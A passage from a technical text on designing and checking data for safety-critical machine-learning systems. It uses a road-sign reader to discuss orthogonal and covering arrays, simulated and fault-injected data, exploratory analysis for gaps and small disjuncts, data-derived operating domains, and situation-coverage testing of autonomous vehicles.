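| 4 | Dusk | Dry | 50 m | Faded |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | 80 m | Clean |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | 20 m | Partly hidden |
| 7 | Night | Dry | 80 m | Partly hidden |
| 8 | Night | Rain | 20 m | Faded |
| 9 | Night | Fog | 50 m | Clean |

In any two columns of the table, each of the nine possible pairs of levels occurs exactly once. There are six ways to pick two columns, so the nine runs cover all 6 × 9 = 54 pairs. No smaller set of runs could cover them all, because light and weather alone have nine pairs.

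The nine runs cover only a third of the possible triples. There are four ways to pick three columns and 27 combinations of values for each, which makes 108 triples. Each run contains four, so nine runs can cover at most 36, and these nine reach that maximum. The 72 missing triples include a sign 80 metres away in fog at night, which may be the most dangerous of all.

Changing one factor at a time would also take nine runs, one for a starting point, such as run 1, and two for each of the four factors. It would cover only 30 of the 54 pairs, and no run would combine two difficult conditions.

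Statisticians call the table an orthogonal array of strength 2. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) defines an array of strength t, for factors with two levels, as one in which any t columns contain every combination of levels equally often. The same definition works for three levels. To get strength 3, the team can number the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2 and keep every combination whose four numbers add to a multiple of 3. The levels of any three factors then determine the level of the fourth, so each of the 108 triples occurs exactly once in the 27 runs.

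A covering array is less strict, because every combination of t levels must occur at least once but not equally often. This is useful when factors have different numbers of levels or when some combinations are impossible. *FairSense* (2025), which uses covering arrays to choose settings for simulations of machine-learning systems, gives the example of ten on/off parameters. Twelve runs cover every pair of settings, compared with 1,024 runs for the full set, but six are enough. There are ten ways to pick three runs out of five, so each parameter can be on in a different set of three. Any two sets share a run, so both parameters are on together at least once. Each set also has a run that the other lacks, which covers the two cases where only one parameter is on. A sixth run with everything off covers the remaining case.

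The evidence that pairs are often enough comes from ordinary software. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that 67% of the failures in one NASA application each needed only one parameter value to trigger them. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93% of the failures, and combinations of up to three for 98%. No failure in any of the systems studied needed a combination of more than six values. But they warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software.

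These figures may not carry over to a sign reader. A bug in hand-written code is often triggered by explicit conditions, such as a pressure below 10 and a volume above 300, so it makes sense to count the parameters involved. An image model receives thousands of pixels, and its code contains no explicit condition for fog, so we can't assume that its failures depend on only two or three of the factors a planner named.

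### Why simulated trials need other designs

If the team films run 1 twice on a real road, the two videos will differ, because clouds move and the camera shakes. Repeating the run shows how much the results vary when the planned factors stay the same. Many simulators have no such variation, because a deterministic program gives identical output when rerun with the same inputs (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989, *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*). Repeating a run in such a simulator would only duplicate an image, so the team should use the computing time for a new combination of factor settings.

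The rule against repeating runs may not apply to simulators that include chance, as many newer ones do, for example by moving simulated pedestrians at random. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019) show in *Replication or Exploration?* that repeating runs can help when the output is noisy. A team should therefore check whether its simulator uses random numbers before ruling out repeats.

Physical trials have a further difficulty because the team cannot control the weather. It will probably film runs 3, 6 and 9 whenever there is fog. If it has only one foggy day, anything else peculiar to that day, such as a dirty windscreen, coincides with fog throughout the data. Filming on several foggy days weakens this association. A simulator avoids the problem because the team can set the weather for each image.

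A simulator can also place a sign at any distance, so there is little reason to use only three. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000, reprinted from 1979) describes Latin hypercube sampling. To choose N runs, the team divides the range of each factor into N equally probable intervals, draws one value from each interval, and matches the values of different factors at random. A hundred images would have a hundred different values each for distance, height of the sun and rate of rainfall, spread over the whole range of each factor.

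McKay and colleagues tested Latin hypercube sampling on a reactor-safety program that calculates how pressure falls after a water pipe bursts. They estimated the average pressure from 16 runs, and repeated this 50 times each with Latin hypercube sampling and simple random sampling. The Latin hypercube estimates varied about a quarter as much as the random-sampling ones. Random sampling would have needed roughly 16 times as many runs to match that precision.

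They also proved that the method beats random sampling when the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. A sign reader may not meet this condition. As the sun climbs, a dark sign becomes easier to read, then glare may make it harder to read, and then it becomes easier again.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads samples across each factor separately, but it does not guarantee even coverage of any pair of factors. Most of the distant signs could, by chance, end up in light rain. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a remedy for planned data collection, the maximin Latin hypercube, which uses a search that favours designs with points far apart.

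### What training data need from a design

Most classical designs are meant for estimating a few numbers, such as the average effect of fog on the error rate. A learning algorithm uses the data to build the whole model, so a design that is good for estimation may be poor for training.

One difference is which interactions an experimenter may neglect. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) contrasts the two aims for surrogate models, which are fast learned substitutes for slow simulations.

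Factorial designs aim to estimate each effect without contamination from the others, and some assume that higher-order interactions are negligible. Designs for learning are meant to spread samples evenly so that the model has no blind spots. In the nine runs above, foggy night images always show a clean sign at 50 metres. An experimenter could accept that, but a model trained on those images would have to extrapolate to faded signs in fog at night.

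The label must also be a factor in the design. If the team films stop signs in runs 1 to 5 and speed limits in runs 6 to 9, the model can get eight of the nine runs right from the light alone, by answering "speed limit" at night and "stop" otherwise. Every type of sign therefore has to appear in every run. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much a model can learn from such accidental clues. Models trained only on the backgrounds of photographs from nine classes named the correct class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The study also compared models' accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and from a random class, to measure how much the models relied on the background.

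*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) crossed labels with backgrounds in this way. The researchers took 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways, seven round and seven triangular, and added a mirror image of each. They then put each of 18 prohibition symbols into all 14 round signs, and each of six warning symbols into all 14 triangular ones. Because signs of the same shape shared the same backgrounds, a model could not infer the symbol from the background. The researchers also shrank the images to imitate distance, which reproduces the loss of detail but not the haze between a camera and a distant sign.

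Training also takes many samples for each run, since nine photographs would be too few to train a neural network well. Each row of the table therefore has to represent hundreds of images that differ in everything the plan does not specify, such as the street, the camera angle and the individual sign.

*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* says that experimental design is not widely used in the AI literature. It mentions one application that suits safety work, splitting a data set into training and test portions according to the combinations they contain. The sign-reading team could train on the nine runs and test on some of the other 72 combinations. This would show whether covering pairs had been enough for this model.

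*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an experimental design to choose training conditions. A harness is the software that connects a language model to its tools and instructions, and its parts can be combined in very many ways. The researchers select a small set of harnesses in which every version of each part appears equally often, as does every pair of versions from different parts. This is the same strength-2 balance as in the nine runs, and it also does not control combinations of three parts.

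### Synthetic data as planned data

A plan often requires images that are too dangerous or expensive to film. Simulators can supply these images already labelled, which avoids slow manual work. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a synthetic collection of German road signs, reports that marking and checking every pixel of a single image took 90 minutes on average for one well-known set of street scenes.

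The collection has 105,500 images, 500 for each of 211 types of sign. Software draws the conditions of each image from stated distributions. For example, it chooses among 327 surroundings, each with its own lighting, and in three-quarters of the scenes it places a tree that may cast a shadow. It draws motion blur uniformly from 0 to 10 pixels. The published data include the values drawn for each image, so an assessor can check why any image looks as it does. Sielemann and colleagues can also change one value while keeping the rest of the scene fixed and see how a model responds, which would be almost impossible on a real road.

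Good physical formulas exist for light but not for rust, stickers or vandalism, so the team simulated that damage with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network makes artificial images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. The team trained the GAN on just over 200 worn signs, then used it to add similar wear to clean drawings of other signs.

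A generative model can recombine features of its training data, but it cannot be relied on to supply features the data lacked. If none of the 200 signs had moss on it, the generated signs are unlikely to have realistic moss. Sielemann and colleagues name several limits of their method. It does not support grey as a sign colour, because grey marks the dirt in its templates, and it largely removes any link between a type of sign and the damage it tends to suffer. It also leaves out retroreflection, which makes real signs shine in a car's headlights. A model trained on these images might therefore be poorly prepared for night driving, when drivers depend most on retroreflection.

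Before a team relies on a simulator, it needs two kinds of evidence. The first, verification, shows that the program correctly carries out the calculations its designers intended. Some checks need only a simple formula. In a basic camera model, the width of a sign in pixels is fW/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, W is the sign's actual width and Z is its distance from the camera. With f = 1,000, a sign 0.6 metres wide should be 30 pixels wide at 20 metres and 12 pixels wide at 50 metres. If the simulator draws it 15 pixels wide at 50 metres, it has a bug. Koehler and Owen point out that running a program on a well-chosen spread of inputs can also uncover bugs and show which combinations of inputs are likely to crash it.

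Validation shows that the simulated world resembles the real one closely enough for the purpose. A team might photograph a real sign, record the light, weather and distance, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the two images. It should also compare the model's answers for both, because a difference too small for people to notice may still affect a neural network. Ashmore and colleagues say that more complex simulations need more evidence, and they cite machine-learning systems affected by simulation bugs.

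The practical test is to train on synthetic images and measure performance on real ones. Sielemann and colleagues did this with the 43 types of sign that their collection shares with a standard set of real German photographs. For comparison, they used an older synthetic collection made with the CARLA driving simulator. They cite an earlier study on recognising car makes and models, which found that synthetic training data could generally match the performance of a real data set.

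That result is encouraging, but an average over ordinary photographs is weak evidence about rare conditions. To measure the loss for hidden signs in fog at night, the team needs real photographs of such scenes, and it probably turned to the simulator because it had none. A partial solution is to collect a few real images of each rare condition and keep them for testing, since a test needs far fewer images than training does.

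### Broken sensors

Simulation is also the main way to sample the failure domain, the inputs that reach a model when another part of the system has failed. For a camera, engineers follow the signal from the lens to the model and list what can go wrong at each step. The lens can crack, a row of sensor pixels can stop working, the exposure control can stick, and a faulty connection can freeze the image or drop part of it.

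Some of these faults are easy to collect, for example by unplugging a cable. Most are too expensive or dangerous to collect from real systems, so engineers inject them into good data. They write a function that takes a normal image and a severity and returns the image that the broken system should produce. The function returns an earlier frame to imitate a frozen camera, or sets a row of pixels to black to imitate a dead row. The type and severity of the fault then become factors in the design, so the team can combine a dead row with fog or a distant sign.

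Ordinary sensor error needs separate treatment from faults. Even a working camera produces some noise, and Ashmore and colleagues suggest adding samples that reflect the sensor's known precision. Engineers can measure this noise directly, but they usually have no such measurements for a fault.

Small mistakes about where a fault enters can make the injected images unrealistic. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from its neighbours. A dead pixel on the sensor therefore affects the pixels around it, and compression may smear the mark further. An engineer who paints a black dot on the finished image creates a sharp speck that the real camera would never produce. A model could learn to ignore such specks and still fail when a real pixel dies.

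Comparing injected faults with those in real broken cameras would settle the question, but few broken cameras are available. An engineer can crack a lens on purpose, but this produces only one of countless possible crack patterns. Faults that come and go, such as a loose connection that fails only when the car is hot, may never appear in the laboratory. A team can still use injected faults to find weaknesses, since a model that fails on a crude imitation of a dead row of pixels needs attention, but good results on such imitations are much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

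### Factors that nobody listed

The main objection to planning is that a plan covers only the factors its author thought of. The nine runs do not cover snow, stickers or signs in two languages. Because the table includes every pair of its own factors, it looks complete and could give an assessor false confidence. In *Experimental Design in the Complex World*, Hahn (1984) similarly concluded from six real experiments that designing an experiment involves much more than choosing a matrix of points.

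Randomisation is the classical answer, and Fisher (1937), in *The Design of Experiments*, links it to the validity of an experiment. The team controls the factors it knows about and randomises the rest, such as the order of filming and which camera records which sign. If a team shuffles ten snowy backgrounds and ten bare ones before pasting ten wolves and ten huskies onto them, the chance that every wolf gets snow is 1 in 184,756. The shuffle breaks the link between animal and background even if nobody suspected that the background mattered.

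Randomisation cannot add conditions that are unavailable during data collection, however. If the team films from May to August, randomising the order of filming will not add snow to the data. Randomisation may also miss rare conditions. If 1% of streets have signs in two languages, a random sample of nine streets has a 91% chance of including none of them. With 300 streets, the chance falls to about 5%.

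Expert review can add factors that shuffling would not produce. People from different trades notice different things. A road-maintenance worker knows that lorries knock signs out of line and that moss grows on the shaded side, while a delivery driver may have seen a speed-limit sticker on the back of a van. The team can ask reviewers to list factors separately, before they see the plan, so that it does not limit what they think of.

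If the reviewers add nothing, the plan may be complete, or they may share the author's blind spots. The team can get some independent evidence by taking a random sample of images from ordinary driving and looking for conditions that the plan does not mention. If it finds none in 300 images, it can be about 95% confident that such conditions occur in fewer than 1% of images from that kind of driving. Even a rate just below 1% could affect many signs a year for a car that passes thousands. The check also works only for conditions that a person can see in the image.

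## The case for exploring the data that exist

A team that looks through 300 random images for conditions its plan left out is doing exploratory data analysis, examining data without deciding beforehand what to look for. Teams that inherit their data may have few other ways to check it, because nobody can reshoot ten years of hospital scans and the people who chose the scanners may have left. But faults often leave traces in the data even when nobody recorded them. For example, a car's thermometer might write 0 whenever its cable comes loose. Even if this fault appears in neither the requirements nor the logs, a histogram of the temperatures will have a tall spike at 0 °C, which gives the team a reason to investigate.

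The best argument for exploring data is that a plot can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, whereas a written requirement or a collection plan can catch only those its author imagined. The statistician John Tukey, who gave the approach its name, wrote in 1980 that "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated" (quoted in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*). Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, go further and call exploratory analysis necessary for assurance that data sets have the desired properties.

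### Clues and confirmation

In *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, Tukey (1980) compares exploration to detective work. Good exploratory tools turn up many clues, some of them misleading. Confirmatory analysis examines data that nobody has explored yet, usually with a method the analyst chose beforehand because of a theory, a practical purpose or an earlier exploration.

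Much analysis falls between the two, because people calculate margins of error on data they have already explored. Tukey calls this critical analysis and points out that these margins cover only the uncertainty that shows up as differences within the data. If every image came from one camera, no calculation on those images can estimate how well the model would perform with a different camera.

*“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, rejects the distinction, arguing that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking models. This has some merit, since the spike at 0 °C is surprising only to someone who expects temperatures to vary smoothly. But for a safety argument, it matters whether the analyst chose the question before or after seeing the data, because a large data set contains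 many patterns that arose by chance.

### Plots of one feature and of two

The simplest technique is to plot each feature by itself, which Ashmore and colleagues say can be surprisingly informative. Tukey lists what to check in a single batch of numbers before summarising it: the shape of the distribution, how coarse the recorded values are, and any change over time. In a set of road-sign images, two humps in the distribution of brightness might mean two cameras had different settings. Distances that are all multiples of 5 metres suggest somebody estimated them by eye. If the images become steadily blurrier from March to June, the lens may have been getting dirty.

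Plots of single features can all look fine while a combination is missing. Suppose a team inherits 400 images of road signs and counts them by light and distance:

| Light | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright day | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Overcast | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| Dusk | 30 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| Night | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

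Each feature looks fully covered on its own, with 100 images at every level, but the joint table contains no images of signs more than 60 metres away at night. If light and distance were unrelated, about 25 images would fall into that group, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in a hundred billion, so something must have kept those images out. Perhaps the labellers threw away every image in which they could not read the sign, which removed the hardest cases from the data.

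Joint plots can also expose a feature that predicts the label suspiciously well, a possible sign of data leakage. But these plots become harder to manage as features are added. Twenty features have 190 pairs, which a patient analyst can look through, but 1,140 triples, which are also harder to draw. Some gaps appear only in triples. For example, the nine runs for the road-sign reader covered every pair of conditions but only a third of the triples.

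### Dense and sparse regions

Software can search for gaps that people cannot see. Ashmore and colleagues suggest comparing how densely the data sample different regions, and they cite a measure called the gap ratio. Bishnu, Desai and colleagues (2014), in *Uniformity of point samples in metric spaces using gap ratio*, define it for any set of points P in a space where distances make sense:

gap ratio = R / r

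Here R is the greatest distance from any point in the space to its nearest sample, and r is half the distance between the two closest samples. A large R means a large region has no samples, and a small r means at least two samples are close together.

Suppose five images show signs at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres, and the system has to work from 0 to 100 metres. The closest pair is 20 metres apart, so r is 10. No distance in the range is more than 10 metres from a sample, so R is also 10 and the gap ratio is 1. If the images were instead at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 90 metres, r would be 1 and R would be 37, because a sign at 53 metres is 37 metres from the nearest sample. The ratio would then be 37.

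The ratio can mislead when a data set includes near-duplicates, as video does. Adding a sixth image at 50.1 metres to the evenly spaced set reduces r to 0.05 and raises the ratio from 1 to 200, even though every part of the range is still covered at least as well as before. Reporting R and r separately is safer. With more than one feature, the ratio also depends on how many metres of distance the analyst treats as equal to one step of darkness.

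### Large empty boxes

A gap in the data is more useful to a team if somebody can describe it. An empty hyper-rectangle is a box in feature space that contains no samples, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The missing corner of the table is one. It can be written as a rule that there are no night images of signs beyond 60 metres, so a camera crew knows what to photograph. Ashmore and colleagues mention that the running system could also recognise when an input falls near the middle of a large empty box, where the model has no training data.

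Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie (2017), in *Big Holes in Big Data*, explain that a data set may have a large hole because the collectors gathered too little data or because the combination of values is impossible. They consider a hole interesting if it reveals missing data or an impossibility that nobody knew about, or if somebody already suspected it and wants confirmation. Small holes are uninteresting because every finite data set is full of them. The software cannot distinguish an impossible combination from a missing one, so somebody who knows the roads has to decide.

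Finding the largest box is easy with one feature, where it is just the widest gap between neighbouring values. With n samples and k features, the number of boxes that cannot grow any further without taking in a sample can be of the order of nᵏ⁻¹, and exact methods soon become impractical. Lemley and colleagues search at random instead:

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and sort its values.
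2. Pick a random point. For each feature, find the nearest recorded values below and above it. No sample has a value between those two, so the box they form must be empty.
3. Expand the box in every direction until it meets a sample or the edge of the space, taking the features in random order so that none gets an advantage.
4. Repeat many times and keep the largest boxes. Random points land in large holes more often than in small ones, so the search tends to find the large ones early.

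On 100 records of students' knowledge with five features each, an older exact method took about 25 minutes to find the largest empty box, and the random search found the same box in under half a second. Lemley and colleagues then searched a set of 5,522 protein structures, each described by 39 numbers. All 100 runs found the same largest box, which filled 44% of the scaled space. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no larger box exists, because every run used the same method and could have missed the same one.

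Extreme values can distort the scaling. If one sign in a data set is 800 metres away and all the others are within 80, then 90% of the distance scale is empty, and the search will report a large hole that has little to do with the conditions that matter. Analysts should check the single-feature plots and deal with such values before running the search.

### Regions with one class, and small disjuncts

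The same kind of search can look for regions that contain samples of only one class. Ashmore and colleagues cite Ashmore and Hill's *Boxing Clever* (2018) for this technique. If every night image in a data set shows a stop sign, the night region has plenty of samples, but the model has no examples from which to learn the difference between a stop sign and anything else after dark. A single-class region can also be harmless. Nearly all red octagons are stop signs, so a region of red octagons should contain only that class.

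Small disjuncts, which are small, isolated regions of inputs that all belong to one class, are harder to judge. For example, British school-crossing patrols hold up round signs that tell drivers to stop, while most signs with that meaning are red octagons. In a data set described by shape and colour, a few patrol signs would form a small disjunct labelled "stop", far from the octagons and surrounded by other round signs such as speed limits. A model that ignored this region would lose almost no overall accuracy, but a car relying on that model would drive past people who are stopping traffic for children.

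But labelling mistakes look much the same. If labellers get 1% of 10,000 signs wrong at random, they make about 100 mistakes, and a single image labelled "stop" among the round signs could easily be one of them. Four such images close together are better evidence, because the chance that four particular images are all mislabelled is one in 100 million. Even with 10,000 such groups, the chance that any group is entirely mislabelled is at most one in 10,000.

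That calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. The four images may be consecutive frames of one video, all mislabelled in the same way. Counting cannot resolve this, so the team has to look at the images or collect more from that region. Automatic cleaning is risky because a program that deletes every sample whose label differs from its neighbours' may delete the patrol signs along with the mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues suggest using single-class regions, exploratory analysis and domain knowledge to help find small disjuncts, but still list the task as unsolved.

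### Searching for groups on which a model fails

Once a model has been trained, the team can also explore the data through the model's errors. The team runs the model on labelled images that it did not train on, marks each answer right or wrong, and uses software to find groups of images on which the model is wrong unusually often. If the images have recorded attributes, the software can check every attribute and every pair of attributes. It can also fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict where the model will be wrong. If there are no attributes, the software can group similar images, and a person then works out what the images in a group with many errors have in common.

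Suppose a model misreads 500 of 10,000 signs, an error rate of 5%. The search might find that it misreads 24 of the 60 faded signs in the rain, or 40%. Those 60 images are too few to affect the average much, so the overall error rate would not reveal the problem. The search can also find small disjuncts, since a model that ignores the patrol signs will get most of them wrong.

The search for failures cannot find any where there are no samples, so it would find nothing wrong with distant signs at night in the inherited set of 400. The team still needs the search for empty boxes. The search for failures also assumes that the labels are correct. If every labeller called the patrol signs "speed limit" and the model learned to do the same, the software would count each of those answers as correct.

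### Images and text

Dividing the space of possible inputs into boxes and looking for empty ones works for features such as distance and brightness, but not for pixels, because almost every box in the space of possible images is empty. Two photographs of the same sign, one shifted slightly to the left, can also be further apart in pixel values than photographs of two different signs. Word counts have a similar problem, because "the brakes failed" and "the car would not stop" have similar meanings but share only one word.

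Analysts can instead explore metadata, the recorded facts about each sample. For an image, these might be the time, place, camera and weather, and for a medical note, the clinic, date, language and length. All the techniques above then apply. For example, a joint table might show that every Spanish note came from a single clinic. However, metadata contain only what somebody recorded.

Embeddings can help where metadata are missing. An embedding is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network produces for an image or passage, and training tends to make the lists similar for items with similar content. An analyst can plot the embeddings, group them and look for sparse regions. If the wolf pictures in the wolf-and-husky photographs form a tight group, an analyst who opens a few of them may notice the snow.

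The network's features have no labels, so a camera crew can't tell what to film from the finding that "feature 212 is never above 0.7". The analyst has to look at the images on either side of the gap and guess what is missing between them. Which gaps are visible also depends on the network that computed the features. A network trained to recognise signs may have learned to ignore the weather, in which case foggy and clear images will have similar feature values and a shortage of fog won't show.

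Counting cells does not scale well either. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) draws a box around each cluster of points and measures how much of a larger box these cover together. It divides every side of the larger box into as many intervals as there are points. With 1,000 points and only three features, this gives a billion cells, so the method estimates the coverage from the overlaps between pairs of boxes.

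### Operating conditions inferred from data

Exploration normally compares data with what people know about the world. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center instead propose deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from the data. They point out that experts struggle to write down how conditions such as weather, visibility and landing speed limit one another, whereas records of real operation contain those relationships.

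Their method places a smooth bump over each recorded state. The bump's height at a new condition x, written αᵢ(x), runs from 0 to 1 and falls as x moves away from record i. The method combines the heights into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The team uses held-back records to set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of similar future records, such as 10%, should fall outside the domain.

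This method follows the data more closely than a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points. In a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Christensen and colleagues removed all the records from one region and then checked points inside that region. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of these points, and the new method wrongly accepted 4%.

Using the result to judge completeness is circular. Suppose a team deletes every night image from a set of road-sign images and infers the domain from what is left. The inferred domain shrinks to daytime, and the remaining images cover it as well as the full set covered the original domain. However much the team deletes, the data will look nearly complete, because the method infers the domain from whatever data remain.

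Figures from Christensen and colleagues show how much such a check could miss. They had an independent definition of the domain for two collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They inferred the domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, respectively, and tested each inferred domain with a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were in the true domain. But at the 10% threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. Half of the test conditions were deliberately close to recorded states, so the method probably recovered an even smaller share of the whole domain.

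Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred domain includes any unsafe conditions in the records and omits valid conditions that the records lack. They present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. It seems most useful when a team compares the inferred domain with one that experts wrote without seeing the data. The team can then consider collecting data on conditions that only the experts listed, and check whether the experts forgot any that appear only in the data.

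### Patterns that arose by chance

Anyone who looks at enough plots will find something striking in pure noise, and Ashmore and colleagues warn that too much data can produce spurious correlations. Automated searches make this worse because they examine so many groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define 40 groups singly and 760 in pairs, for a total of 800. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% in every group and each group has ten images. The chance of three or more errors in a given group is about 1.2%, so the search will find about nine groups that have an error rate of at least 30% purely by chance.

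A stricter threshold removes most false alarms, but it also misses real failures in small groups. It is better to treat each finding as a clue and test it on fresh data. The team first writes down which group it will test, such as faded signs in rain, and what result would confirm the problem. It then collects 100 new images from that group. The model will make 12 or more errors less than 1% of the time if its true error rate is 5%, but almost certainly if the rate is 30%.

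Setting part of the data aside before anyone explores it is cheaper than collecting more, and it is enough to expose a pattern that arose by chance. But it does not help with faults in how the data were collected. If labellers discarded every distant sign they could not read at night, the reserved images will lack those signs too. The team has to film distant signs at night to find out how the model performs on them.

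## Covering every situation or sampling as in real use

A team that decides to film distant signs at night also has to decide how many to film. It could film the same number for every combination of light and distance, because a model may not learn to read signs that are rare in its training data. Or it could film each combination in proportion to how often a car passes such signs, so that the model's error rate on the data estimates its error rate on the road. If distant signs at night make up 1% of the signs a car passes, a set of 1,600 images divided equally among the 16 combinations would have 100 of them, and a set drawn from ordinary driving would have about 16.

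### Building situations from components

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) state the first approach most clearly in *Situation coverage*, where they propose it for testing autonomous robots. They imagine a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and drives onto what it identifies as grass. The grass is covered in snow, so the brakes have no effect and the robot slides towards a group of children. Software testers usually measure how much of the program their tests have run, or how many of the written requirements they have checked. If neither the program nor the requirements mention snow on grass, both measures could reach 100% without anyone noticing the fault. Alexander and colleagues therefore measure how many of the situations the robot could meet are included in the tests. This matters more for robots than for most machines because no human is watching closely enough to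 step in.

They also argue that testers often share the programmers' misunderstandings, so the tests have gaps where the program has faults. If the testers only list the components of the world and let software combine them, they are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes.

Their worked example is a simulated car at road junctions. Roads can leave a junction in any of four compass directions, and at least one must, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The example also has four kinds of road user, namely cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. A team could require each shape and each road user to occur at least once, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 requirements, or it could require every road user to occur at every shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60. Situation coverage is the share of requirements that the tests meet, so tests that meet 45 of the 60 have 75% coverage. Adding five kinds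 of weather would raise the 60 to 300, though the team could require only that every pair of values occur together at least once, as in a covering array.

Some combinations of conditions cannot occur, and counting them would make full coverage impossible. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) describes a grid for vision systems that removes these combinations before testing, using rules about which conditions exclude each other.

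The team also needs a rule for when a situation counts as covered. A map may contain both a lorry and a T-junction without the car ever meeting the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues consider it more powerful to record coverage during the run, once the car has had to respond to a lorry at that junction.

Treating everything in a box as equivalent relies on what they call a uniformity hypothesis, that the system behaves, or at least fails, the same way throughout the box. In their example, a car that ignores how far a lorry's back wheels swing out might collide with it only when the lorry comes from the north and the car from the east. The 60 boxes do not record directions, so a team could cover them all and still miss the fault. They suggest testing each box several times with random variations, and want a theory that justifies the choice of boxes, based for example on what has caused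 problems in similar systems. They also say nobody should rely on situation coverage alone. Aviation guidance likewise treats its own coverage measure as one part of a wider safety effort.

### From tests to training data

Alexander and colleagues designed situation coverage for tests. A team that applies it to training data has to make some further arguments.

If the uniformity hypothesis holds, one test can stand for every other case in its box. Training requires a different claim, that the examples in a box are enough for the model to learn the rest of it. One photograph of a lorry at a T-junction covers its box but is far too little for training, so the team needs a minimum number of examples per box and a reason for that number. It could train the model with 10, 50 and 200 images from one box, test each version on other images from that box, and see where the error rate stops falling.

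The boxes also have to reflect the conditions in which the model makes errors, which may not match the differences people notice. A network might detect lorries and cars equally well but miss any vehicle in front of a bright sky. A grid based on vehicle type would then look full even if the data lacked examples of vehicles against a bright sky.

Recorded data also do not react to the model. A recording shows only what followed from the original driver's decisions, whereas in a simulator another driver can brake when the car does, and the test includes what happens next. This is a serious limitation when testing a model that steers, though it hardly affects one that reads signs.

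### Coverage-guided tests against random tests

If situation coverage is useful, tests that cover more situations should find more faults. Researchers at the University of York have checked this by planting faults in simulated vehicles and comparing coverage-guided tests with random ones.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes each test map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's starting point to its target. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6³ = 216 boxes. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty box. The random method ran every map it generated, for the same computing time. The guided method filled about 80% of the boxes and the random method 36%, but both found all seven planted faults. The average guided map revealed 5.05 of the seven faults,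 compared with 4.50 for the average random map. The largest differences were for two faults that appear only when the car overtakes, probably because the guided maps had longer journeys. In a further experiment, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

They suspected that the faults were too easy to find. The simulated car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, so they had to choose faults obvious enough to stand out.

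A more realistic simulator gave a similar result. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) sent a car with a camera to a T-junction, where it met another vehicle. The vehicles could take 12 combinations of routes, and each of eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction, had six levels. The coverage-guided method favoured the routes and levels it had used least. The table shows the number of collisions in 100 runs.

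| Planted fault | Random tests | Coverage-guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| The car ignores detections with less than 95% confidence | 69 | 58 |
| The car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| The car brakes only when the other vehicle is extremely close | 40 | 37 |

After subtracting the 30 collisions that happened without a planted fault, Tahir and Alexander counted 39, 24 and 10 collisions due to the faults in the random tests, and 28, 21 and 7 in the guided ones. Random testing found slightly more each time. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first one (69 collisions against 58 before the subtraction) about one time in ten.

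They see the main benefit as more trustworthy failure rates for each combination of routes, because the guided tests used each combination about equally often. In the random tests, some combinations came up so rarely that their measured failure rate was 100%. This helps a developer who wants to know where a car is weak, but 100 runs leave only about eight per combination. Three collisions in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%.

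The tests also covered very few full situations. With twelve route combinations and eight conditions at six levels each, there are 12 × 6⁸ possible situations, or about 20 million. Because the method balanced each condition separately, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of covering combinations of conditions.

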